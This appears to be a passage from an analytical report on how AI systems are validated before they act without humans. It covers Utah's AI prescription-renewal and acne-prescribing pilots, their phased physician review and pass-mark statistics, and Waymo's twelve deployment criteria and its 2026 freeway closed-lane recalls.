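The partners decided not to extend the trial, and Mateen is now working to bring the tool to health systems in other countries. The case for this is better records, a low price and a clinician who can overrule every alert. That case does not support a version that acts without the clinician. Clinics elsewhere that adopt the tool would do well to copy Penda's shadow-mode comparison group, which showed in the first month that displaying the alerts was changing very little.

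## Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewal

At Penda, a clinician made every decision. The US state of Utah is testing whether AI can make one routine decision, renewing a patient's existing prescription, without a clinician. Doctronic, a company that offers a free AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors, runs the first pilot. Its agreement with the state reduces physicians' review in three phases. In the first five months, Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. The state's medical board called for the pilot to be suspended, but the state refused. According to the latest progress reports, Doctronic was still in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal. In October 2026, however, the state announced that another company's AI could write first prescriptions.

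Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant one for up to a year at a time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The office, the Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. The system went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The state announced it on 6 January 2026, so some accounts date the agreement to January.

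### What the system may renew

The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list attached to the agreement had 192 drugs in nine classes, including inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances.

A patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the label of the old prescription. The software matches the names and searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything more recent. The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects the patient has noticed and what else they take. It also asks about recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal.

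Otherwise the AI must escalate the case to a physician licensed in Utah. The triggers include a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, signs of a drug complication, and any case outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but doesn't state them, so outsiders can't tell how complex a case must be before a human takes over.

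### From checking every renewal to checking a few

In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before a renewal reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, physicians review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses the escalated cases every quarter.

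Accounts of the first threshold differ because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy changed it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. (The signed text counts patients, who may each renew several drugs.) Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move.

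Checking 250 renewals from each group is an improvement over checking a pooled sample of 250. The original list had five drugs in its class of blood thinners. If patients had requested each class in proportion to the number of drugs it had on the list, the pooled sample would have included six or seven blood thinner renewals, and the whole class would have advanced based on those few. If the new groups match the nine classes, physicians will have checked 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time the last group moves on.

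The signed agreement requires review of every case in phase two, and the office's list of later contract changes does not include one to this requirement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, a figure that probably comes from phase three.

In phase one, a physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Renewal without a doctor is the aim of the later phases. Headlines have caused confusion about this; *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) said in July that Utah had let a chatbot renew prescriptions "without a doctor".

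### Pass marks with and without numbers

Doctronic's agreement lists three benchmarks for phase one: the share of requests that the AI approves, the agreement rate with physicians, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. It doesn't set a number for any of them. The office says that a clinical tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it advances, and that a missed benchmark stops the advance. Without numbers, that rule can't be applied, and whoever decides on phase two can look at the results first and then judge whether they are good enough.

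Utah's agreement with Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, is more definite. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out, and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and must agree on more than 99%. The company then moves to monthly random samples. The drug list is also narrower, with no antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The AI must hand over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

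Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first 250, because the rule requires an agreement rate above 98% and five would make it exactly 98%. It can have at most nine in the next 1,000.

A system can pass even if its true agreement rate is below the pass mark. The rule of three applies only to samples with no failures, but the same method gives a 95% bound for samples with a few. With four disagreements in 250, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 3.6%, so true agreement could be as low as 96.4%. With nine disagreements in 1,000, it could be as low as 98.4%.

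To find the chance that a system passes the first gate, let d be its true disagreement rate and add up the probabilities of zero to four disagreements:

P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

For a system with 97% true agreement, d is 0.03 and the five terms add up to a 12.8% chance of passing. If the rule had been "at least 98%", a system with five disagreements would also have passed, and the chance would have been 24%. The table repeats the calculation for other systems, treating cases as independent.

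| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate (at most 4 in 250) | Chance of passing the second gate (at most 9 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 98% | 44% | about 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The second gate is much harder to pass, but up to 1,000 requests go through without a physician's prior approval before a system reaches it. A system with 97% agreement that passed the first gate by luck would produce about 30 disputed decisions in those 1,000 requests. Legion and the state don't need to wait for all 1,000, because a system can't pass after its tenth disagreement. At 97% agreement, the tenth would come after about 333 requests on average.

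### The first results

The state published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

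The table uses these percentages to fill in the four boxes from the first section, scaled to 1,000 requests. It counts cases where the physician wanted more information as holds, and overly cautious escalations as cases the physician would have renewed.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
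| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Across all requests, the agreement rate is 85%, with a kappa of about 0.61. The most important figure for safety is in the second column: the AI escalated 193 (75%) of the 258 requests that a physician would have held, and recommended renewing the other 65. In phase one, a physician catches such cases before the pharmacy receives them, but in phase two a physician would see them only afterwards.

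When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. If those cases count as correct renewals, the share of holds that the AI caught rises from 75% to 90%.

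Counting agreement by either physician can only raise the score, because the second physician sees only the cases in which the first disagreed with the AI. Suppose that each physician would accept 80% of a system's renewals, and that physicians judge independently. The first would accept 80%, and the second would accept 80% of the rest, so the system would score 96%. If both had to agree, it would score 64%. The 97% is a fair measure of how often at least one of up to two physicians would defend the renewal, but it is not an ordinary agreement rate and should not replace the 91% at a gate.

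Second opinions are still useful, because a physician who asks for a laboratory result may be more cautious than most colleagues, though the first physician's view is no more authoritative than the second's. Utah told the medical board in its slides, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If so, 91% may be near the most that any system could achieve on this task. But the published percentages can't establish that, because the second physician reviewed only disputed cases. A fairer design would send a random sample of all cases, including those the first physician approved, to a second physician who doesn't know the first one's answer.

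The choice of measure could decide whether a system passes. An agreement rate of 91% means 22 or 23 disagreements in 250 cases, and 97% means seven or eight, but Legion can have at most four to pass. Doctronic would fail by either measure, though the comparison is harsh because its list of drugs is much broader. If physicians reviewing Legion's cases disagree with one another as often as Doctronic's seem to, Legion will fail too, however good its system is. The state should have measured how often two physicians agree on the same renewals before setting a pass mark of 98%.

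Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's physicians. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem and the AI didn't ask the right question, both the AI and the physician could approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it had been overly cautious. The state, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Lowering the threshold for renewal would spare physicians some of the 87 needless escalations in the table, but the system would probably also renew more prescriptions that physicians would have held. It would also change the system halfway through the count of 250, so the count should then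 start again.

### An earlier figure of 99.2%

Doctronic's application to the state relied on a much higher figure from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that it convinced them their system could renew prescriptions safely, and that it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

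Urgent care differs from prescription renewal because patients arrive with a new complaint, and their answers give the clinician much of the necessary information. For a renewal, the clinician has to judge whether a drug the patient has taken for years is still right, which can depend on kidney function or blood pressure that the patient can't report from memory. The standard for a match also seems to have been lenient, since the AI's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in only 81% of the same visits. Two clinicians can disagree about the cause of a sore throat and still both recommend rest and fluids. The 99.2% match rate was a reason to run a pilot, but it was little help in predicting the results.

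*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also criticized the pre-launch evidence as limited, two months before the first results. An offline comparison on old renewal requests, or a period in shadow mode, would have tested the system on renewals before it influenced anyone's prescription. Phase one provides some of that evidence, but only after launch. Requiring a physician to approve each renewal makes this phase safer, but the physician sees the AI's recommendation and may defer to it.

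### What the red team found

An outside red team also tested the system. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy updated its page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office acknowledged that the testers had found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". It concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops, rules that end the automated process, prevented the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

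This was a reasonable argument for continuing phase one, because a manipulated renewal would still need a physician's approval. It is weaker for phase two. Someone who lies to the system to obtain a drug is not a typical user, and drugs that aren't controlled substances can still be dangerous. Blood thinners, for example, can cause severe bleeding. The office should therefore reconsider the red team's findings before it lets any group of drugs advance, but none of the agreement's benchmarks covers those findings.

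The same update reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI and, using a published scale, rated the risk in each as none, minor, or minor to moderate. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the company rated its own system's mistakes and physicians had stopped the disputed renewals before they could harm anyone.

### The medical board's demand

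On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the pilot only after the system was live, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the board.

The board considers each renewal a clinical decision, in which a physician checks the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks may spend years on an outdated treatment. Doctronic argued in its proposal that renewals are largely routine and that clinicians often issue them without speaking to the patient. Both descriptions can be true, since the board describes what a physician should do and Doctronic describes what a busy one often does. A fair test would compare the AI's renewals with ordinary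 ones, including the errors in both, but nobody has published such a comparison from Utah.

The JAMA Health Forum commentary also raised a concern about missed check-ups. Physicians use an expiring prescription to bring patients in, and may then find other problems. An agreement rate can't measure this loss, because a renewal can be appropriate even when the patient would have benefited from a visit. Utah's agreement reduces the problem by limiting the number of renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

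The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the AI office had adopted many of their suggestions. They also reminded the board that it was an advisory body and should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

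The state was right that the office and the regulating agency can legally sign an agreement without the board's consent. Its argument about safety answered only half of the board's objection, because phase two relaxes the safeguard of phase one, physicians' review. The board had asked for a suspension pending discussion, and the state could have compromised by promising to keep every drug in phase one until the board had seen the results. The state did invite the board to review agreement and escalation rates as they came in, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists.

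The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, shared the board's worries. In June it urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight.

The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval, but the board still has no veto. The office now describes the board's criticism as a useful feature of the arrangement.

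### Renewing drugs without the medical record

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. It doesn't show laboratory results, blood pressure or a diagnosis made last month. The office considered whether to require the full medical record in its Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It set out three options:

- Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video visit.
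- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one or the other, and to record the reason if the patient declined.
- Option C would leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended Option B, arguing that renewals often happen without a full record anyway. Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. A strict rule would also exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate and may benefit most from the pilot.

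In the memorandum, the office acknowledges the weakness of this comparison. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient. The office also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's pilot covers. It still judged that a strict rule would add little safety, because physicians reviewed every renewal in phase one and the pilot's drug list already left out drugs that needed routine laboratory monitoring.

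The first reason applies only during phase one, and the second is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The memorandum lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both kinds of drug were on the list. It also proposes that patients taking certain blood thinners have current laboratory values on file, and that those taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

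The results published that month also support a stricter rule. When physicians declined to approve a renewal, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Tuning the system cannot give it a test result it never received. Doctronic could escalate every such case, which would lose much of the convenience, or rebuild the system to read the medical record. Option B begins that rebuilding but lets patients opt out. A sensible compromise would be to apply Option A to drugs whose safety depends on a recent test and Option B to the rest.

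### What the state changed

The office removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, from the list. The memorandum also proposed extra rules for riskier drugs that stayed on it. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI should ask about unusual bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and involve a physician if any answer is worrying. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, should see a physician by day 60 and every three months after that.

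The rules on liability also changed. Doctronic's terms of service had said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that participants may not broadly disclaim liability and must self-insure or buy insurance for harm caused by the AI.

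The position of the physician named on the prescription is less clear. In the signed agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI, merely lends their name to the renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. Yet the office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". Patients can still sue, but the state has given up much of its power to discipline the physician who nominally signs off each renewal. In later phases, that physician may never have looked at the case.

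The state has also begun an independent check of Doctronic's data, which the JAMA Health Forum commentary had found missing from the original plan. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor and one of the critics TechTarget quotes, is on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers. The state declined to suspend the pilot, but it has made substantial changes, most of them after the criticism in March and April.

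The pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it. In October the office still described the move to phase two as needing its approval. The original term also ended that month, and any extension required a new decision.

### First prescriptions

Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026, when Doctronic's pilot had not yet shown that its AI could renew prescriptions unsupervised. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health runs the third pilot, the first in which an AI chooses a drug that no clinician has prescribed to the patient before.

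Nolla's system treats mild and moderate acne in adults. It uses photographs of the face and the patient's answers to choose from treatments that the company has fixed in advance. It may prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and it must stop if the patient has severe acne, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has certain other conditions. This narrow scope makes a serious mistake less likely than with Doctronic's long list of drugs, even though a first prescription is in principle a harder decision than a renewal. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. Doctronic's 99.2% was also the company's own figure.

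Accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription for the first 100 patients, then daily reviews for 500 patients, then weekly reviews of a sample. The office describes two physicians approving each prescription at first, then weekly reviews, then monthly audits of at least 10%. The office presents this as its general model for such pilots, so Nolla's terms may differ.

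Under the office's model, a system must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases" before it can issue prescriptions without prior review. The strength of the second requirement depends on how many of those patients should have triggered a hard stop. Suppose that 20 out of 300 patients were pregnant or otherwise ineligible and the system caught them all. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because the 280 eligible patients provide no evidence about missed hard stops. The company could estimate the miss rate more precisely by testing the system on several hundred invented patients with each disqualifying condition, though invented patients may describe themselves more clearly than real ones.

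Under the new model, a company must also report a critical failure or severe harm to a patient within 24 hours, and the system then automatically returns to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement has no automatic rollback. The office can end the agreement at any time, but if Doctronic breaks its obligations, the agreement requires the office to first ask for fuller reports and a plan.

Outside testing is also becoming routine. New proposals will go to office-approved evaluators. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and share the results. The workload will be large, since the state had earlier asked the medical board for help with about 40 proposals.

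Utah's approval doesn't settle whether federal law allows the pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. If Nolla's system counts as a medical device, it may also need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration.

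## Waymo's twelve criteria for approving a driverless deployment

A driverless car may have only a fraction of a second to act, so nobody can check its decisions first, as a physician in Utah can check every renewal before it takes effect. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, therefore has to predict how safe its system will be before it removes the human driver, and in 2025 it published the twelve criteria it uses to do so. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In November 2026 California nevertheless barred them from its freeways because they kept entering lanes closed for road works. Waymo had already recalled its software for the same fault in June.

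### What Waymo has to decide

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company holds a review before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from inside the company. Each approval covers one combination of hardware and software, in one type of vehicle, for one use such as ride-hailing. It also sets where the cars may drive, for how many miles and in what conditions. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain, which might include city streets in light rain but exclude freeways or dense fog.

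Waymo has to show that the deployment has an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how industry standards and regulators currently define safety. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for the electronics in cars, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. This definition allows for driverless cars sometimes crashing, but doesn't specify how often.

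Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. The paper describes what Waymo measures but omits the target scores, which Waymo sets itself before each evaluation. By contrast, anyone reading Utah's agreement with Legion Health can work out that five disagreements in 250 cases mean failure.

### The criteria and their evidence

The first three criteria in the table cover identifying hazards in advance, the next six cover predicting how the car will drive, and the last three cover handling problems found in testing or service.

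| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Analyses of what could go wrong in the parts, the driving and the operation, with the probability and worst plausible harm of each cause |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Known weaknesses, rated by how feasible an attack is and how much damage it would do |
| 3. Verification and validation | Explicit tests attached to each written requirement |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, with the outcome compared with a reference driver's |
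| 5. Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions and near misses, compared with human crash rates per million miles |
| 6. Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| 7. Rules of the road | Scores on test scenarios, and violations per mile or successes per encounter |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Expert review of notable encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
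| 9. High severity | Performance in foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how often testers find new ones |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and progress in closing them |
| 12. Field safety | Continuous monitoring of cars in service |

Several of these criteria measure whether people have finished their work, as well as how the car performs. For system safety, Waymo tracks the share of planned analyses that its engineers have completed. They can complete all of them and still miss a hazard that nobody thought to include. The ninth criterion partly compensates for this by tracking how often testers find new kinds of dangerous situations. If they still find one every week, the list of known hazards is probably far from complete.

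The fifth criterion requires simulation because collisions are rare. When a test driver takes over to avoid a crash, for example, engineers can simulate what the car would have done on its own and count the result. The sixth keeps Waymo from achieving a low collision rate through excessive caution, since a car that stops in a fast lane endangers the traffic behind it.

### An attentive driver as the reference

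Waymo's collision avoidance tests compare the system with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). Each scenario counts in the system's favour if the system avoids a crash or injury better than the model does, and against it if it does worse. Waymo adds up the results for each group of scenarios, such as conflicts with pedestrians, and each group has its own minimum score.

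Unlike an agreement rate, this comparison measures the outcome rather than the decision. Suppose another car cuts in, the model brakes, Waymo's car changes lanes, and neither hits anything. An agreement rate would count a disagreement, but this comparison rates them equally. It can also show that the system does better than its reference, which agreement with an expert can never show. But the outcome depends on the simulation. If Waymo's car swerves, the software has to predict how other road users would have reacted.

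Adding up results across scenarios can also hide failures. If the system beats the model in 12 of 100 cut-ins and does worse in four, the group's net score is plus eight, but those four cut-ins may share a cause that engineers could fix.

An attentive driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one. The human crash rates used in the fifth criterion come from real traffic, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A system could have a crash rate far below those rates and still be worse than an attentive driver in some situations.

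### Who approves a release

Three tiers of Waymo staff carry out the review. The owner of each evaluation method writes and presents a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approves the targets beforehand, then makes the decision and is accountable for it. A separate team, also within Waymo, writes the safety case and tests whether the process does what Waymo claims.

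No criterion has an automatic veto, and none formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom makes the overall risk unreasonable. They consider it impossible at present to combine such different risks into one number, so the final assessment depends partly on judgement. A single event can still block an entire deployment or restrict one already running, and both have happened at Waymo. Any individual risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an escalated issue, which someone must review and approve within a time limit.

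In a borderline case, the board can approve less than the full deployment. It can exclude driving in fog, release the software to a few cars first, cap the total mileage, or allow more of those miles in cities where the system has a longer record. Suppose Waymo can't rule out a rate of one serious crash per 5 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week could have about ten such crashes a year. If the board caps the first release at a million miles in total, the expected number is at most 0.2. The cap limits the harm while Waymo collects more evidence, though it doesn't make the cars safer.

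A board that can let strength on one criterion offset weakness on another can also persuade itself to approve a weak candidate. Without published targets or results, outsiders can't tell whether it has.

The paper also gives no rule for sending a system back to its designers. It starts from a finished candidate and does not cover the design stage. Waymo applies what it learns on the road to later versions, but none of the twelve criteria limits how many times it may repair the same fault before it must reconsider the design.

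### How freeway driving reached the public

Favarò and colleagues use Waymo's expansion to freeways, a large extension of what its cars were allowed to do, as an example of a change that calls for parallel reviews. These reviews check whether the operations staff and incident-handling procedures are also ready.

Testing begins in simulation and on closed courses, where engineers can make a vehicle stop suddenly in front of the car at freeway speed without endangering the public. The results contribute to the criteria on collision avoidance and high severity. The cars then drive on public freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel who can take over. This stage exposes the system to unscripted traffic.

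After that, the specialist leaves the car and employees become the first passengers. Waymo announced driverless freeway rides for employees in Phoenix in January 2024. In November 2025, it became the first company in the United States to offer them to the public (eWeek, *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*). By November 2026, it offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of the 13 operating areas that Aguilar Prieto (2026) counts in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

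Waymo's paper describes the types of evidence, the review and the gradual rollout, but it doesn't prescribe this order of stages or set a number of miles for each. The order comes from Waymo's announcements and from press accounts such as Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), which reports closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

Regulators must also approve a deployment. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, according to the California State Assembly. For a deployment permit, the company must specify the conditions in which its cars will drive. It must then convince the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, according to the California Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC (2026). The CPUC must also approve passenger service. In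 November 2025, the DMV expanded the area in which Waymo could operate, but CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval for its planned service in San Diego.

### Fewer injury crashes than human drivers

Once cars are in service, Waymo can check its predictions against what happened. In September 2026 it published an analysis of the 271 million driverless miles its cars had covered by the end of June. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company puts the reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

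The comparison multiplies a human crash rate by Waymo's mileage to get an expected number of crashes, then subtracts the actual number. The two published figures imply about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. Chance would typically change a count of 185 by no more than about 27 in either direction, so it can't explain the gap.

A biased comparison could explain part of it. The human crash rate has to come from similar roads in similar places, since a mile in central San Francisco is more dangerous than one in a quiet suburb. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) adds that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes.

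Waymo also chose the method and did the calculation. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found a smaller but still large advantage. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Only a very large bias could erase an advantage that both analyses found. The title of CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception.

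The evidence on deaths is much thinner. About 1.2 people die per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths in 271 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million, barely below the human average. The miles also come from many versions of the software, driving mostly on ordinary streets, so they are weaker evidence about a new version or about freeways.

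### The closed lanes

The first freeway incidents that led to a recall happened about five months after public rides began. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how they tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

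Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put more weight on avoiding another freeway hazard. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Because Waymo owns the cars, the recall meant updating their software rather than calling them in from customers.

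The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, prioritized those zones over other hazards and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June.

By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. In Waymo's next recall documents, Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) found eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The DMV pointed to one incident in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates these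 to 5 and 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places both in the following week, which would fit the three incidents on 9 November.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the incidents had happened after the spring's restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for the closed lanes and one for police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem. It had finished the update for the police recall on 6 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), that recall involved a car that followed an officer's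 directions, then briefly had its view of the officer blocked, after which there was a collision.

Waymo replied that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway rides. It described the episodes to Potter as "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept, because the two filings list 24 cases of cars entering closed lanes, 15 of them on three days. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car wrongly enters a closed lane, the next to arrive may do the same.

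### Which criterion should have caught the fault

The seventh criterion, on rules of the road, seems the most likely to have caught the fault. It requires Waymo to turn each traffic rule into a requirement it can test, and keeping out of a closed lane is a basic rule. The ninth should have covered it too, since a car travelling at speed among road workers could cause serious injuries. The collision avoidance tests were less likely to find it, because their scenarios begin with another road user's action, and in these incidents the Waymo car created the danger. Waymo has not published its scores, so it is unclear whether the reviewers missed the fault or saw some sign of it and judged the risk acceptable.

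Waymo's choice of compliance measure could have made a difference, because the paper allows either a rate per mile or a success rate per encounter. Suppose the fleet had driven 10 million freeway miles that autumn and met 1,000 closures. The 11 incidents would seem very rare at about one per million miles, but less so at one in every 91 closures. A rate per encounter is the better measure for a gate, because it doesn't improve when the cars spend more time on open road.

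Under the twelfth criterion, field safety, Waymo responded quickly in the spring, when the committee met the day after each of the incidents of 19 April and 18 May. It responded more slowly in the autumn, when eight incidents had accumulated by 6 November but driverless cars were still using freeways on 9 November. The state imposed its ban before Waymo stopped the service nationwide.

Waymo's crash analysis could hardly have revealed the problem beforehand. If each of the 13 entries in April and May had injured a road worker, injury crashes would have risen from about 185 to 198, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Waymo's cars seem to make the roads safer overall, and the average is a good measure of that. But closures make up so little of all driving that a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. Favarò and colleagues accept this in principle,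 since they argue that a safety decision needs both overall rates and evidence about particular situations.

Waymo has had similar trouble with another repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed the update.

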